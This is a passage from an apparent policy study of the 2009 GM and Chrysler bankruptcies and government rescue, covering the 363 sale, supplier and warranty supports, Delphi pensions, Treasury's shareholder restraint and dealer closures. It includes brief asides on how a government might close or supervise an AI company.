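GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resigned at the administration's request. Within a week, Rattner and Harry Wilson, a restructuring specialist on the Treasury team, went to Detroit with consultants and bankers to help rewrite the plan (Nygaard, *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module B*). The Treasury lent GM another $2 billion in late April and $4 billion on May 20, which brought its loans to $19.4 billion.

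The new plan lowered GM's break-even point, the size of the whole American car market at which GM would cover its costs. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2009), GM needed a market of more than 16 million vehicles a year before the restructuring and would need only 10 million after it. The trade magazine Work Truck reported that GM lowered its expected market share after 2009 to between 18.4 and 18.9 percent. With that share of a 10 million market, GM would break even by selling fewer than 1.9 million vehicles a year in the United States, compared with about 3.5 million with its 2008 share of a 16 million market.

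| | December 2008 plan | February 2009 plan | Plan used in the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even market, vehicles a year | 12.5–13 million | 11.5–12 million | 10 million |
| American plants in 2012 | 38 | 33 | 33 |
| GM's expected market share in 2012 | 20.5% | 20% | 18.4–18.9% |
| US government money | $18 billion | Up to $30 billion | $49.5 billion |

GM had already proposed in February to cut its plants from 47 to 33, so the Treasury did not impose that number. The Treasury mainly contributed more realistic forecasts, much deeper cuts in debt, and much more public money. The amount the United States committed fell within the range GM had predicted in February for a contested bankruptcy.

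### Why a section 363 sale?

GM was quickly running out of money. In the first quarter of 2009, its revenue was 47 percent lower than a year earlier, and it used up $9.4 billion in cash. Nygaard cites an estimate that keeping the carmakers operating was costing taxpayers as much as $2 billion a month. At that rate, a conventional Chapter 11 case would have been very expensive even if customers had stayed.

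A prepackaged bankruptcy would have been faster. In this type of case, a company gets its creditors' agreement before it files, then asks the court to confirm it. But GM had too many creditors and shareholders for that to be realistic. A section 363 sale avoided this problem, and the Chrysler case had just shown that a court would let a carmaker use one.

Judge Robert Gerber, who heard GM's case, agreed that there was no time for a normal plan. In his *Decision on Debtors' Motion for Approval of (1) Sale of Assets* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, 2009), he called the idea of completing one within 90 days "ludicrous". None of the dozens of experts the Auto Task Force had consulted thought GM could survive a traditional case.

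GM had warned that bankruptcy would drive customers away, and its June sales partly tested that warning. Fleet customers cut back their orders because they did not know how the bankruptcy would affect them. Retail sales were better than expected, partly because people thought the case would end soon. Overall sales were still terrible, but customers did not desert the company. GM's fear of a long bankruptcy was justified, but it had been wrong to treat every kind of bankruptcy as fatal.

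### How $49.5 billion in loans became 60.8 percent of New GM

The Treasury had already lent GM $19.4 billion, and it committed another $30.1 billion to the bankruptcy. GM received $23 billion of this as a DIP loan in early June and the remaining $7.1 billion on July 10, the day of the sale.

The Treasury set up a new company, later named General Motors, to buy the business. The new company paid mainly with a credit bid, in which a lender cancels debt the seller owes it instead of paying cash. In the bicycle example, the bank that Alder owed $10 million could have bid up to that amount for the factory without paying any new money. The Treasury and its Canadian partners had already lent GM cash, much of which GM had spent to stay open, and they now canceled most of that debt in exchange for the working business. Gerber wasn't surprised that no one else bid, since the governments themselves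 were investing mainly to protect jobs and suppliers.

| Owner | What it had lent or was owed | Common shares | What else it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | $49.5 billion | 60.8% | $2.1 billion in preferred stock; $6.7 billion of debt |
| VEBA | About $20 billion | 17.5% | $6.5 billion in preferred stock; a $2.5 billion note; warrants for 2.5% |
| Canada and Ontario | $9.5 billion | 11.7% | $1.7 billion in debt and preferred stock |
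| Old GM, for its bondholders and other unsecured creditors | $27.1 billion in bonds, plus other claims | 10% | Warrants for 15% |

(Preferred stock normally pays a fixed dividend and ranks ahead of common shares. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a set price.)

Preferred stock and debt covered only $8.8 billion of the Treasury's money. In effect, the Treasury exchanged about $40 billion for common shares, and it would recover that money only if all of New GM's common stock was eventually worth more than $65 billion. It later sold its shares at a loss. Nygaard explains that some members of the Auto Task Force disliked owning such a large company but concluded that too much debt would leave New GM as weak as the old one. Chrysler, by contrast, received most of its support as loans that it had to repay.

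Several bondholders argued that the Treasury's money was not really a loan. If the court treated it as an investment in GM's stock, the Treasury would rank behind them and could not use its claim to buy the company. Gerber applied an eleven-factor test. Three factors favored the bondholders: GM had too little capital when it borrowed, no private lender would have made the loan, and GM had set aside no fund for repaying it. But Gerber ruled that the loans were genuine. The Treasury had demanded interest, collateral and a repayment date, and had taken separate warrants as its stake in any recovery.

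### Bondholders and the union

GM offered its bondholders a 10 percent stake in New GM and the warrants, which they would share with other unsecured creditors. The Treasury reported that holders of at least 54 percent of the bonds had accepted. Nygaard writes instead that 54 percent of the holders, with more than two-thirds of the debt, voted for the exchange. This difference could have been decisive under the two-thirds rule for a normal plan, but it did not matter in a section 363 sale.

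The UAW agreed to lower labor costs and accepted shares in place of much of the money for its health trust, the VEBA. The trust could choose one director but could not vote its shares. The Treasury said that in almost every respect these concessions went further than the Bush administration had demanded. By 2011 GM's average labor cost had fallen from about $70 an hour to $56, close to Toyota's $55 at its American plants.

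The VEBA still did much better than the bondholders. If New GM's common stock were worth $30 billion, the VEBA's shares would be worth $5.25 billion. With its note and preferred stock at face value, it would have $14.25 billion, or 71 cents for each dollar it was owed. The unsecured creditors' shares would be worth $3 billion. Half of their warrants let them buy 7.5 percent of the company at a price based on a $15 billion valuation, and these would add about $1.1 billion. The other half would have no immediate value. If the creditors' claims totaled $35 billion, they would get about 12 cents on the dollar.

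Gerber justified the difference the same way the Chrysler judge had. His case was easier in one respect, because GM's bondholders had no collateral and therefore no legal right to be paid before the VEBA. The court also accepted an estimate that they would receive nothing in a liquidation, so they had reason to complain about unequal treatment, but not to claim that the sale left them worse off than a shutdown would have.

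### What New GM took and what it left behind

New GM took nearly all of the assets and chose which liabilities to accept.

| | New GM | Old GM |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Most factories, the four main brands and most supplier contracts | About $1.2 billion in cash, some real estate and its interests in Saturn companies |
| Workers and retirees | The UAW contract, the main pension plans and new payments to the VEBA | Employment claims that New GM had not accepted |
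| Car owners | Written warranties and recalls | Implied warranties, which the law adds to a sale |
| Injuries | Accidents after the sale, even in older GM vehicles | Accidents before the sale, and illness from asbestos |

Under the original agreement, New GM would have accepted injury claims only for vehicles delivered after the sale. It later agreed to also cover future accidents in older vehicles, but people who had already been hurt still had to seek compensation from Old GM.

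Gerber called this the only truly debatable issue in the case. Section 363 lets a company sell property free and clear of any "interest in such property". A bank's mortgage on a factory is plainly such an interest, but an injured driver's lawsuit is much less clearly one. Gerber found that the wording did not settle the question and that courts around the country disagreed. He approved the protection for New GM because earlier rulings in his region, including the Chrysler decision, supported it. The protection became controversial again in 2014, when GM recalled cars with a deadly ignition-switch defect.

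### What closed inside the rescue

The rescue saved only part of GM. On May 31 the company announced that it would close 11 plants and idle another three, the planned reduction from 47 to 33. It cut more than 20,000 jobs and planned to drop almost a third of its dealers.

GM kept Chevrolet, Cadillac, Buick and GMC. By March it had decided to sell or close Saab, Saturn and Hummer. It also gave up Pontiac after the Treasury complained that GM still had too many unprofitable models. GM wound down Pontiac and Saturn, sold Saab in 2010, and closed Hummer after failing to sell it.

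The administration also refused to pay for the rescue of Opel, GM's European business, which had 55,000 employees. Germany provided a €1.5 billion loan while Opel looked for a private partner. GM's new board later rejected the proposed deal, kept Opel and restructured it. The refusal therefore did not lead to Opel's closure, but it shows that the administration was willing to risk one when most of the damage would be abroad.

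The government could therefore preserve GM while closing the parts that lost money, and those closures helped make the smaller company viable. GM could stop making Pontiacs without endangering Chevrolet, but a company whose products all depended on the same technology might not be able to separate them so easily.

### Was the July deadline a bluff?

The Treasury had said it would stop funding GM if the court did not approve the sale by July 10. At the hearing, a group of bondholders asked Gerber to reject the sale anyway. They claimed to represent 1,500 investors, but Gerber could count only three, with about 0.01 percent of the bonds. They argued that the government cared too much about GM to let it die, so he could ignore the deadline and make everyone negotiate a normal plan.

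Gerber refused to take the risk. He did not think the Treasury would abandon GM if he took an extra day or so to decide. But if he rejected the sale, the Treasury would have to pay for an open-ended fight among creditors while customers lost confidence. He also recalled that a federal indictment had destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. In an earlier case, creditors of the cable company Adelphia had assured him that the government would never do that again, and he had declined to rely on that too.

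The bondholders were probably right about what the government wanted. Obama's advisers agreed that GM had to survive, and the administration had just been flexible about its threat to abandon Chrysler. Yet the deadline worked even if it was partly a bluff, because nobody could test it without risking the company. Arthur Andersen's collapse also shows that a government can destroy a large firm without ordering it to close, and perhaps without intending to.

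The legal standard came from a 1983 case about Lionel, a toy train maker whose creditors wanted it to sell its profitable stake in an electronics company. The appeals court blocked that sale because the creditors' insistence was the only reason for it, but held that a judge could approve a sale when there was a good business reason. Gerber found such a reason in GM's falling value and lack of any other lender, and he saw nothing legally new in GM's sale.

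Berringer, in *It's All Just a Little Bit of History Repeating*, agrees that the GM and Chrysler sales were typical, but he means this as a criticism. He argues that managers and powerful creditors have controlled American restructurings since the railroad failures of the nineteenth century, often at the expense of smaller creditors. Private lenders have used DIP loans in the same way. In 2002 the lender to US Airways obtained five of the airline's twelve board seats and a promise of 37.5 percent of its stock.

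Gerber approved the sale on July 5. In another opinion, he refused to delay it or send the dispute directly to the federal appeals court. The sale closed on July 10, the fortieth day of the case. Old GM became Motors Liquidation Company, and its bankruptcy was still open in 2021.

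## How production, suppliers, car loans and warranties were kept going

Quick court sales gave GM and Chrysler new owners and smaller debts, but both companies also needed parts to build cars, lenders to finance their dealers and customers, and buyers who trusted their warranties. Bankruptcy could make these harder to get, because a supplier already short of cash might not survive losing most of what a bankrupt carmaker owed it. As Goolsbee and Krueger point out, bankruptcy law reorganizes one firm at a time, without regard to the damage to others.

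### How one missing part stops a factory

Over the previous decades, suppliers had taken over more of the work of making a car. The big makers of seats, electrical systems and other components usually sold to several carmakers. In 2009 their trade association, the Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association, submitted data showing that 66 percent of Chrysler's suppliers also served GM and 54 percent served Ford. Several of the largest suppliers, including Lear, American Axle and Visteon, were in serious financial trouble.

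Car factories rely on just-in-time delivery, in which parts arrive shortly before workers need them, so a plant can run out within days if a supplier stops shipping. *Delphi Bankruptcy* (Clowers, 2012), testimony for Congress's audit office, describes what a GM official told the bankruptcy court about Delphi, GM's former parts division. The official said Delphi was the only source of many parts, including some that went into almost every line of vehicles GM sold in North America. If Delphi held back even a small fraction of its shipments, the official said, GM plants might have to close within days, and GM would need at least several months to find other suppliers and test their parts.

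When Ford argued for rescuing its competitors, it feared a chain reaction among the suppliers they shared. If Chrysler had closed, a seat maker might have lost a third of its sales and failed. GM and Ford plants that used its seats would then have stopped too. Those plants would have ordered nothing from their other suppliers, some of which might also have failed.

Strikes and natural disasters at a single supplier had stopped production across the industry before, which was some evidence for the danger. The overlap figures are weaker evidence because they count shared suppliers without showing how much each one depended on Chrysler, or whether another firm could have made its parts. They also came from a trade association whose members wanted help. Goolsbee and Krueger's point about replacement parts was a good reason to expect fewer job losses, since about half of the supply chain's workers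 made them, but sales of those parts would not have kept a car factory running if it had run out of seats.

A supplier can also go bankrupt without stopping its shipments. Delphi had been in bankruptcy since 2005 and was still supplying GM in 2009. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel, 62 suppliers went bankrupt in 2009 and only five in 2010. The industry survived these failures, but GM and Chrysler had both been rescued. It was reasonable to fear a chain reaction, especially if GM failed, but nobody knows how far the damage would have spread without the rescues.

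A government thinking of closing a company may learn most by comparing how long customers can manage without its products with how long they would need to replace them. GM estimated that it could manage for days without Delphi's parts but would need months to replace them. Businesses that had built their operations around one AI company's models could face a similar gap, though some might switch to a competitor much faster.

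### Guaranteeing suppliers' bills

Suppliers usually waited 45 to 60 days after a shipment to be paid. They could normally borrow against the unpaid bills, known as receivables, or sell them. By early 2009, banks doubted that GM and Chrysler would pay and had stopped lending against the bills, which left suppliers short of money for wages. On March 19 the U.S. Treasury offered up to $5 billion to replace this credit, on terms set out in its *Auto Supplier Support Program*.

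A seat maker that had shipped $1 million of seats to GM could pay a 2 percent fee, or $20,000, for a government-backed guarantee of payment whatever happened to GM. If it needed cash immediately, it could instead sell the bill to the program at a 3 percent discount, for $970,000.

GM and Chrysler each set up a separate company to run the program, using money from the Treasury and some of their own. The automakers chose which suppliers and which bills to cover. They knew better than Treasury officials which parts they could not replace, but this arrangement gave them a lot of power over firms that badly needed help. The Treasury did not intend to save every supplier because it thought the industry had too many factories. It described some failures as a "natural, albeit painful, part of the business cycle."

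The Treasury cut the amount available to $3.5 billion in July and eventually lent only $413 million, $290 million through GM's company and $123 million through Chrysler's. By April 2010 it had recovered the full amount, plus about $116 million in interest and other payments. The program paid some suppliers after GM's bankruptcy. Just Auto reported that the Japanese companies Denso and Yazaki had recovered part of what GM owed them and would probably recover most of it.

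The program may have worked even though it lent little. A guarantee can reassure a supplier and its bank without anyone drawing on it, and the new carmakers took over many of the old companies' supplier contracts and bills. But the program covered only parts that suppliers had already shipped, and their bigger problem was a lack of orders. In the first four months of 2009, according to Canis and colleagues, sales of North American-built vehicles fell 61 percent at Chrysler, 49 percent at GM and 35 percent at Ford from a year earlier. Sales at Toyota, Honda and Nissan also fell by at least a quarter. At the worst point, suppliers were using only 45.9 percent of their capacity, compared with more than 70 percent in normal times.

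Matsumoto (2022), in *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module F*, calls the program's results mixed and finds it hard to judge how much it helped. The repayments show that it cost taxpayers little, but not how many suppliers it saved.

### Loans for dealers and buyers

Dealers usually buy cars from the factory with a loan, called floor plan financing, and repay it as they sell the cars. In 2008 GMAC, GM's former finance division, financed 81 percent of GM's sales to dealers and 32 percent of its sales to the public, according to Matsumoto and Nygaard's *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module D*. If GMAC had stopped lending, many dealers could not have stocked GM cars, even for customers who wanted to pay cash.

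Most of GMAC's losses came from mortgages. Its mortgage subsidiary, ResCap, lost $10 billion in 2007 and 2008, while its car-lending business lost about $0.6 billion. The mortgage losses hurt GMAC's credit rating and made it more expensive to raise money for car loans.

On December 24, 2008, the Federal Reserve allowed GMAC to become a bank holding company, which gave it access to more of the government's emergency lending. The Fed approved the change unusually quickly, over the objection of Governor Elizabeth Duke. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation guaranteed $7.4 billion of GMAC's new debt. The Treasury invested $17.2 billion in GMAC over the following year, more than the roughly $12.5 billion it lent to Chrysler. By the end of 2014, it had recovered $19.6 billion from its GMAC investment.

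Chrysler Financial, which had been separate from Chrysler since 2007, also received government help, but GMAC took over its loans to dealers in May 2009. The government could therefore keep credit available to Chrysler's dealers without keeping the same lender. The Treasury sold its stake in Chrysler Financial to Cerberus a year later. The Congressional Oversight Panel criticized the Treasury for doing surprisingly little to find out what the stake was worth.

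The Treasury estimated that if both finance companies had failed, Americans would immediately have bought 1.5 million to 2.5 million fewer cars, mainly because dealers could not have financed their inventory. That would be 15 to 25 percent of a market of 10 million. This estimate also relied on figures from the industry. Another lender could sometimes take over, as GMAC did for Chrysler's dealers, but GMAC itself depended on public money. With credit markets frozen, GM's dealers would have had trouble finding a replacement for GMAC.

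### Warranties that could outlast the carmaker

On March 30, when Obama raised the possibility of bankruptcy, he also announced a program to protect the warranties on new GM and Chrysler vehicles. If a carmaker expected warranty repairs on a car to cost $1,000, the program set aside $1,250, of which the carmaker paid $150 and the Treasury lent $1,100. The money went to a separate company that would be safe from the carmaker's creditors. If the carmaker could no longer honor its warranties, this company would pay another firm to take them over.

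Buyers did not have to apply for the warranty program. The government's fact sheet, *Warrantee Commitment Program*, told them that the Treasury would "commit to honoring" their warranties if the manufacturer could not. But according to the Yale New Bagehot Project's *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module G*, the legal promise came from separate companies that GM and Chrysler had set up. The Treasury only lent those companies money. This difference could have mattered if repairs had cost much more than expected.

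The Treasury lent $280.1 million to back Chrysler's warranties on April 29 and $360.6 million to back GM's on May 27, each within days of the company's bankruptcy filing. None of the money was needed for repairs. The Treasury got the loans back in July, along with $5.5 million in interest from Chrysler.

It is unclear whether the program persuaded anyone to buy a car, and the Yale New Bagehot Project found no study that had tried to isolate its effect. GM's revenue stabilized in the quarter the program began but did not generally start to recover until after the bankruptcy. The program covered only vehicles sold during the restructuring, so people who already owned a GM or Chrysler car depended on the new companies to take over their warranties, which both did.

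| Support | Most the Treasury offered | What it provided | Result for the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' bills | $5 billion | $413 million in loans | Repaid, plus about $116 million |
| GMAC | – | $17.2 billion of investment | $19.6 billion recovered |
| Warranties on new cars | $1.1 billion | $641 million in loans | Repaid, plus $5.5 million |

### What stopped anyway

Even with the rescue, Chrysler idled most of its plants during its bankruptcy and restarted many of them only at the end of June, after the sale had closed. GM had already scheduled shutdowns of several weeks at 13 North American assembly plants that spring and summer, because dealers had too many unsold cars. Dealers could keep selling from their stock, but suppliers lost more orders. Because suppliers had no new orders to bill to idle plants, they also had fewer bills to sell to the Treasury's program, which may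 help explain why they used it so little.

These stoppages were expensive because the carmakers had high fixed costs. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2013), Matthew Feldman, the auto team's legal adviser, said that each week in which GM earned "little or no revenue" in bankruptcy would have cost taxpayers $1 billion. That is more than twice the estimated rate Nygaard cites for keeping the carmakers afloat. Feldman's figure is probably too high for the actual bankruptcy, since GM kept selling cars in June, but it helps explain why the team feared a longer one.

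Production paused despite the supports, but they helped keep suppliers, dealers and customers in place so that the factories could start again. A temporary stop with funding and a restart date is much less damaging than a permanent closure, even if the assembly lines are equally idle for the first month.

### Delphi: the supplier GM could not lose

GM made Delphi an independent company in 1999. Delphi went bankrupt in 2005 after heavy losses, but it remained GM's largest supplier of components and accounted for 11.3 percent of its North American purchases in 2008. Delphi's financing agreement with its bankruptcy lenders expired on April 21, 2009, while GM was preparing for its own bankruptcy. The lenders could then seize Delphi's assets and break up the company.

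The Treasury wanted to protect GM's supply of parts, end Delphi's bankruptcy quickly and spend as little of GM's money as possible. GM partly reversed its 1999 separation from Delphi to make sure it got its parts. It took back Delphi's steering business and four other operations in New York, Michigan and Indiana, which made products such as engine systems, climate controls and electronics. A new British partnership bought most of Delphi's assets in a sale that closed on October 6.

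No company took over Delphi's remaining pension plans. In July 2009 the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the federal pension insurer, ended all six and became responsible for paying the benefits. The plans were about $7 billion short. The PBGC expected to cover $6 billion of that, and retirees lost the rest because the law limits what the PBGC can pay. Just under half of the people in both the hourly and salaried plans had their benefits cut.

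GM made up the difference for only some retirees. Suppose Delphi had promised a union worker and her supervisor $3,000 a month each, but the insurer would pay each only $2,200. If the worker belonged to the UAW and had moved to Delphi from GM in 1999, she could get the other $800 from GM, while her supervisor would get nothing more.

| Retirees | Promise from GM in 1999 | Bargaining position in 2009 | Did GM top up their pensions? |
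|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | Yes | The union represented most of GM's workers | Yes, as part of GM's bankruptcy sale |
| Electrical workers' union (IUE) and steelworkers' union | Yes | Delphi's sale needed these unions' consent | Yes, after GM had first refused |
| Smaller unions | No | Some of them objected in court | No |
| Salaried staff | No | They objected in court | No |

GM had a better reason to honor the 1999 promises than pleasing the unions. The top-up promise protected hourly workers against a shortfall that already existed. At the end of 1999, Delphi's hourly pension plan had only 69 percent of the money it needed, while the salaried plan had 123 percent. GM and the Treasury thought GM had met its responsibility to the salaried workers by handing over a fully funded plan, and the company official who decided against a top-up for them compared it to paying for their pensions twice.

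But the old promises were not enough by themselves, because the IUE and the steelworkers had them too and New GM still insisted it owed their retirees nothing. GM changed its position in September, when it needed the two unions' consent to finish Delphi's sale and secure its parts. The UAW did not have to wait, because GM could not operate without UAW members. The Dayton Daily News' *Feds didn't restore Delphi pensions because retirees had 'no leverage'* reported that the special inspector general for TARP reached a similar conclusion about the salaried retirees, who could do nothing to delay GM's bankruptcy.

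Officials also disagreed about who had made the decision. Clowers testified that the Treasury appeared to have left the pension questions to GM's business judgment. Christy Romero, the special inspector general, rejected this account of the UAW top-up in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Oversight of the SIGTARP Report on Treasury's Role* (2013). She said the Treasury was buying GM's business, so it decided which obligations the new company would accept. Her office found that the top-up was on the UAW's list of priorities and that nobody had bargained over it. The Treasury's 40-day deadline had also strengthened the union's position, because GM had expected to need 60 to 90 days.

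The Treasury replied that there were "sound commercial reasons" for the payments, and that some of its officials said the inspector general's report had misquoted them or taken their words out of context (CNNMoney, 2013). Romero's account of the UAW decision is more convincing, because her staff had interviewed people on both sides of the deal and the buyer clearly had the final word. Clowers's account better fits the later agreement with the other two unions, because by then New GM was operating and no longer needed the Treasury's consent.

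Republicans at the hearing called the outcome political favoritism, while Democrats called it a business decision. The treatment of the IUE and the steelworkers suggests that bargaining power can explain most of it, but that doesn't make the result fair. A private buyer might reasonably pay only the people it needs, but this buyer was spending public money, and the salaried retirees had done nothing to cause Delphi's failure. The government could have paid them itself or asked GM to contribute, which Romero said in 2013 GM could still choose to do.

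Delphi's salaried retirees sued the PBGC over the loss of their pension plan. In *Congress Should Restore Full Delphi Salaried Pensions*, they accuse the insurer of abandoning its duty to them because the government was buying most of GM. The PBGC said it had acted independently, because Delphi could no longer support the plans and its lenders were threatening to seize the assets. But the Treasury secretary sat on the insurer's three-member board while his department was paying for GM's rescue, so the retirees had reason to question whether anyone in the government was putting their interests first.

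## The state as owner: a new chief executive, conditions and restraint

When the Treasury was only GM's lender and had no vote, it removed the chief executive and required the company to rewrite its plan. After it became the majority shareholder, it promised to leave the managers alone and mostly kept that promise.

### Removing Rick Wagoner

A company's board normally hires and fires its chief executive. In March 2009 the Treasury owned no voting shares in GM, only warrants for non-voting stock. But GM had missed several conditions of its $13.4 billion loan and needed more money to survive the spring. Nygaard records that the Treasury asked GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign as part of its March 30 commitment to fund the company for another 60 days. The board could hardly refuse without risking that money.

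Fritz Henderson, GM's president, took over and led the company into the bankruptcy he had opposed in December. This suggests that the lender's terms mattered more than the change of leader.

At the 2013 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, members quoted the special inspector general's finding that the auto team had "played a direct role in GM's decisions and operations", starting with the replacement of the chief executive. The Treasury had described its role as advisory, a poor description given that GM could not realistically refuse the request to replace him.

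Goolsbee and Krueger report that about half the directors also left and that several top executives lost their jobs or moved to other posts. The Congressional Oversight Panel names four new directors whom the Treasury chose: two private equity executives and the former heads of a railroad and a telecommunications company. Elsewhere the panel says the Treasury chose ten of the 12 directors. Canada and the VEBA each chose one of the other two, so the ten probably include directors the Treasury kept from the old board.

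### Harsher terms than the banks got

The government had given banks money from the same fund without demanding sweeping changes in their management or operations. Citigroup had received $45 billion, almost as much as GM. Shareholders and creditors of the rescued financial firms also did considerably better than those of GM and Chrysler.

The government treated companies differently even within the auto rescue. GMAC, the finance company, received $17.2 billion and never went through bankruptcy, which benefited its existing shareholders and creditors. The panel explains that the government wanted to restructure the whole car industry and that its controlling stakes let it do so. GM and Chrysler had also been declining for a long time, which gave officials a reason to want new leaders. But GMAC had caused much of its own trouble through mortgage lending, so poor management does not fully explain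 who got the harsher treatment. A company's past conduct may not reliably predict how severely a government will treat its owners and managers.

### Conditions first, then restraint

In mid-2009 the administration set out how it would behave as an owner of private companies:

- It was a "reluctant shareholder" and would sell its shares as soon as practicable.
- It could set conditions before investing, including a restructuring or a stronger board.
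- After that, it would stay out of daily operations and put no government employees on the boards.
- It would vote only on core matters, such as the choice of directors and major transactions.

Rattner described the same sequence, in which the government would set business goals, pick executives and directors, and then step back. Most of the intrusive decisions therefore came at the start, when the companies most needed money.

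Some conditions stayed in force afterward. In October 2009 Kenneth Feinberg, the official who oversaw pay at companies with exceptional TARP support, ruled on pay for GM's 25 highest-paid employees. Their cash pay fell 31 percent from its 2008 level, and their total pay fell by about a quarter. He could also review how GM paid its next 75 highest earners. His office would keep these powers until GM had repaid its rescue money.

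The original loan agreements listed American jobs, domestic manufacturing and energy-efficient vehicles among their purposes. The Treasury was more specific at Chrysler, where it tied some of Fiat's extra shares to production in the United States.

Managers at GM and Chrysler also spoke with Treasury staff at least once a month, reporting on revenue, market share and balance sheets. The Treasury maintained that its staff only listened. GAO's *Treasury's Exit from GM and Chrysler Highlights Competing Goals* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, adds that the auto team compared the companies' progress with their restructuring plans and studied when to sell. Investors need this kind of information, but it was unlikely to reveal a safety problem such as the defect in GM's ignition switches.

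### Did the Treasury keep its promise?

The Congressional Oversight Panel concluded, with qualifications, that the Treasury had shown restraint as a shareholder. By January 2011 the Treasury had voted its GM shares three times: to elect directors, to split the stock before GM's public offering, and to change the company's charter to protect its tax benefits. It had never voted its shares in Chrysler or GMAC. GM confirmed that its managers had chosen the timing of the public offering, although the Treasury and the Canadian government had the right to force one.

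The panel relied largely on what the Treasury and the companies told it, and both had reason to play down the government's influence. The panel doubted that any large private shareholder would have been so passive.

Treasury officials played a significant part in choosing Edward Whitacre, who became GM's chief executive on December 1, 2009. This is hard to reconcile with the administration's statement that a strong board would select the managers. Daniel Akerson, one of the directors the Treasury had appointed, replaced Whitacre in September 2010, becoming GM's fourth chief executive in less than 18 months. An owner that fills most of the board and helps choose the chief executive has a great deal of control, even if it stays out of product decisions.

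The Treasury also gave an inconsistent account of its power over GMAC. In November 2010 it told the panel that the company could decide for itself when to sell shares to the public. But the Treasury held preferred stock that it could convert into common shares, and investors could not know what they were buying until it decided how much to convert. After converting part of its stake, the Treasury called the conversion a necessary step toward a public offering. The panel suspected that officials wanted to claim the same hands-off role at every company, whether or not the claim was true.

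Even a silent government can affect a company it owns. Lenders may charge less because they expect another rescue, while investors may stay away because they fear political interference. GM believed that some customers avoided its cars because they disliked the government's policies, but it would not give the panel its evidence.

### The AmeriCredit purchase

The government demanded a veto over any GM transaction above $100 million as a lender in December 2008, but as the majority owner in July 2010 it declined to block GM's $3.5 billion purchase of AmeriCredit, which specialized in car loans to people with poor credit.

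GM had a sensible reason to buy AmeriCredit. Ford and Toyota had their own finance companies, while GM had sold most of its own, GMAC, in 2006, and analysts thought this put GM at a disadvantage. But the Treasury was also a major owner of GMAC. If AmeriCredit grew into a competitor, GMAC might find it harder to repay the public.

The Treasury could not have been neutral about the purchase. GMAC had a near-monopoly on lending to GM's dealers, which may have made loans more expensive for customers. Blocking the purchase would have protected GMAC at the expense of GM and perhaps of car buyers, while allowing it put some of the money invested in GMAC at risk. The Treasury's rule did not resolve the question, because it permitted votes on "major corporate events or transactions", and a $3.5 billion acquisition could reasonably count as one.

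Allowing the purchase was probably the better choice, since GM had a clear business need and the harm to GMAC was uncertain. The panel's stronger complaint was that the Treasury apparently never studied whether to merge GMAC back into GM. The panel worried that the hands-off policy had kept officials from examining options that might have served taxpayers better, though it did not say that a merger would have been right.

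### A tenth of Chrysler

At Chrysler, the Treasury had less influence to give up. It owned about a tenth of the company, too little to decide when Chrysler would sell shares to the public or to get the higher price that buyers pay for control. The panel concluded that the Treasury had little authority to act for taxpayers, even though it had committed $12.5 billion to the company.

The Treasury's stake in Chrysler was small because the deal that saved the company gave most of the shares to the VEBA and Fiat. The Treasury had the most influence at the beginning, when it was negotiating that deal and choosing directors. A government that expects to need influence later must take a large stake or write its powers into the first agreement.

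### What would count as success?

Administration officials described the goals of the rescue differently. Ron Bloom of the auto team told the panel in July 2009 that the rescue would be more successful the more money the government recovered, though he also spoke of preserving jobs and fixing the companies' long-term problems. In a White House video in November 2010, Goolsbee, by then chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said the investment "was about saving American jobs." Officials also wanted to return the companies to private ownership quickly.

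These goals could conflict. GM might become more valuable by cutting jobs, and the Treasury might get a better price for its shares by waiting. When GM sold shares to the public that November, the Treasury sold many of its own for $33 each, although it needed $44.59 to be on course to recover all its money. It said it wanted to end government ownership as soon as possible. The panel thought this might be reasonable but found it hard to judge, because officials had cited different goals at different times. GAO also saw a tension between selling early and getting the most for taxpayers.

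The panel also warned that judging the Treasury only by its own goals might be too generous, since not everyone shared the Treasury's view of what government should do. With several goals to choose from, officials could describe almost any result as a success. They would have been easier to hold to account if they had ranked the goals in 2009.

The case for restraint was still good. The rule reassured investors that the government would not behave unpredictably, and it answered some of the public's objections to state ownership. Officials had written it before any particular dispute arose, so it might help them resist the temptation to meddle later. The panel found no sign that GM, Chrysler or GMAC had planned anything reckless, and concluded that the policy had apparently done no harm, apart from possible missed opportunities.

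But Treasury staff also said they would not have stopped a company from following a plan that looked foolhardy even to an outsider. That restraint may be tolerable when a bad plan would mainly cost shareholders money, but it would make little sense if a government had taken over an AI company because its systems were dangerous. Managers would make many of the riskiest decisions, such as what to train, how to test it and when to release it, in their daily work. The government would have to supervise those decisions itself or give another body the power to do so.

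### Closing dealerships faster

The closure of car dealerships tested how far the government could stay out of business decisions and how well those decisions could withstand political pressure. By the usual counts, Chrysler closed 789 of its roughly 3,200 dealerships and GM closed more than 1,100 of its 6,100. GM had chosen 1,454 for closure but later reinstated some.

Neither company's managers had planned to cut dealers so quickly. In February 2009 GM proposed to lose 1,650 dealers by 2014, nearly a third of them by selling or closing the Saturn, Saab and Hummer brands. On March 30 the auto team said this was too slow. GM then decided to drop 1,454 dealers by October 2010, about 1,000 more than it had planned to lose by then. Chrysler had also planned to spread its closures over five years.

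| | GM | Chrysler |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers before the closures | 5,591, without Saturn, Saab and Hummer | 3,181 |
| Chosen for closure | 1,454 (26%) | 789 (25%) |
| Time to close | Up to 16 months | 22 days |
| Company appeals | 935 appeals, 64 successful | None allowed |
| Compensation from the company | $587 million in total | None |

The auto team based its case for closing dealers on a comparison with Japanese companies. A typical GM or Chrysler dealer sold fewer than 500 new cars a year, while a Toyota or Honda dealer sold more than 1,000. The team reasoned that with fewer competitors nearby, the remaining dealers could earn more and invest in better showrooms and staff. Its consultants expected these dealers to win only 75 percent of the closed dealers' business in the first year, but the team thought that by the fifth year they would sell 25 percent more than the larger network had.

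Bankruptcy also offered a rare chance to drop dealers without the delay and expense that state franchise laws impose. Bloom called this "taking the pain and getting past it."

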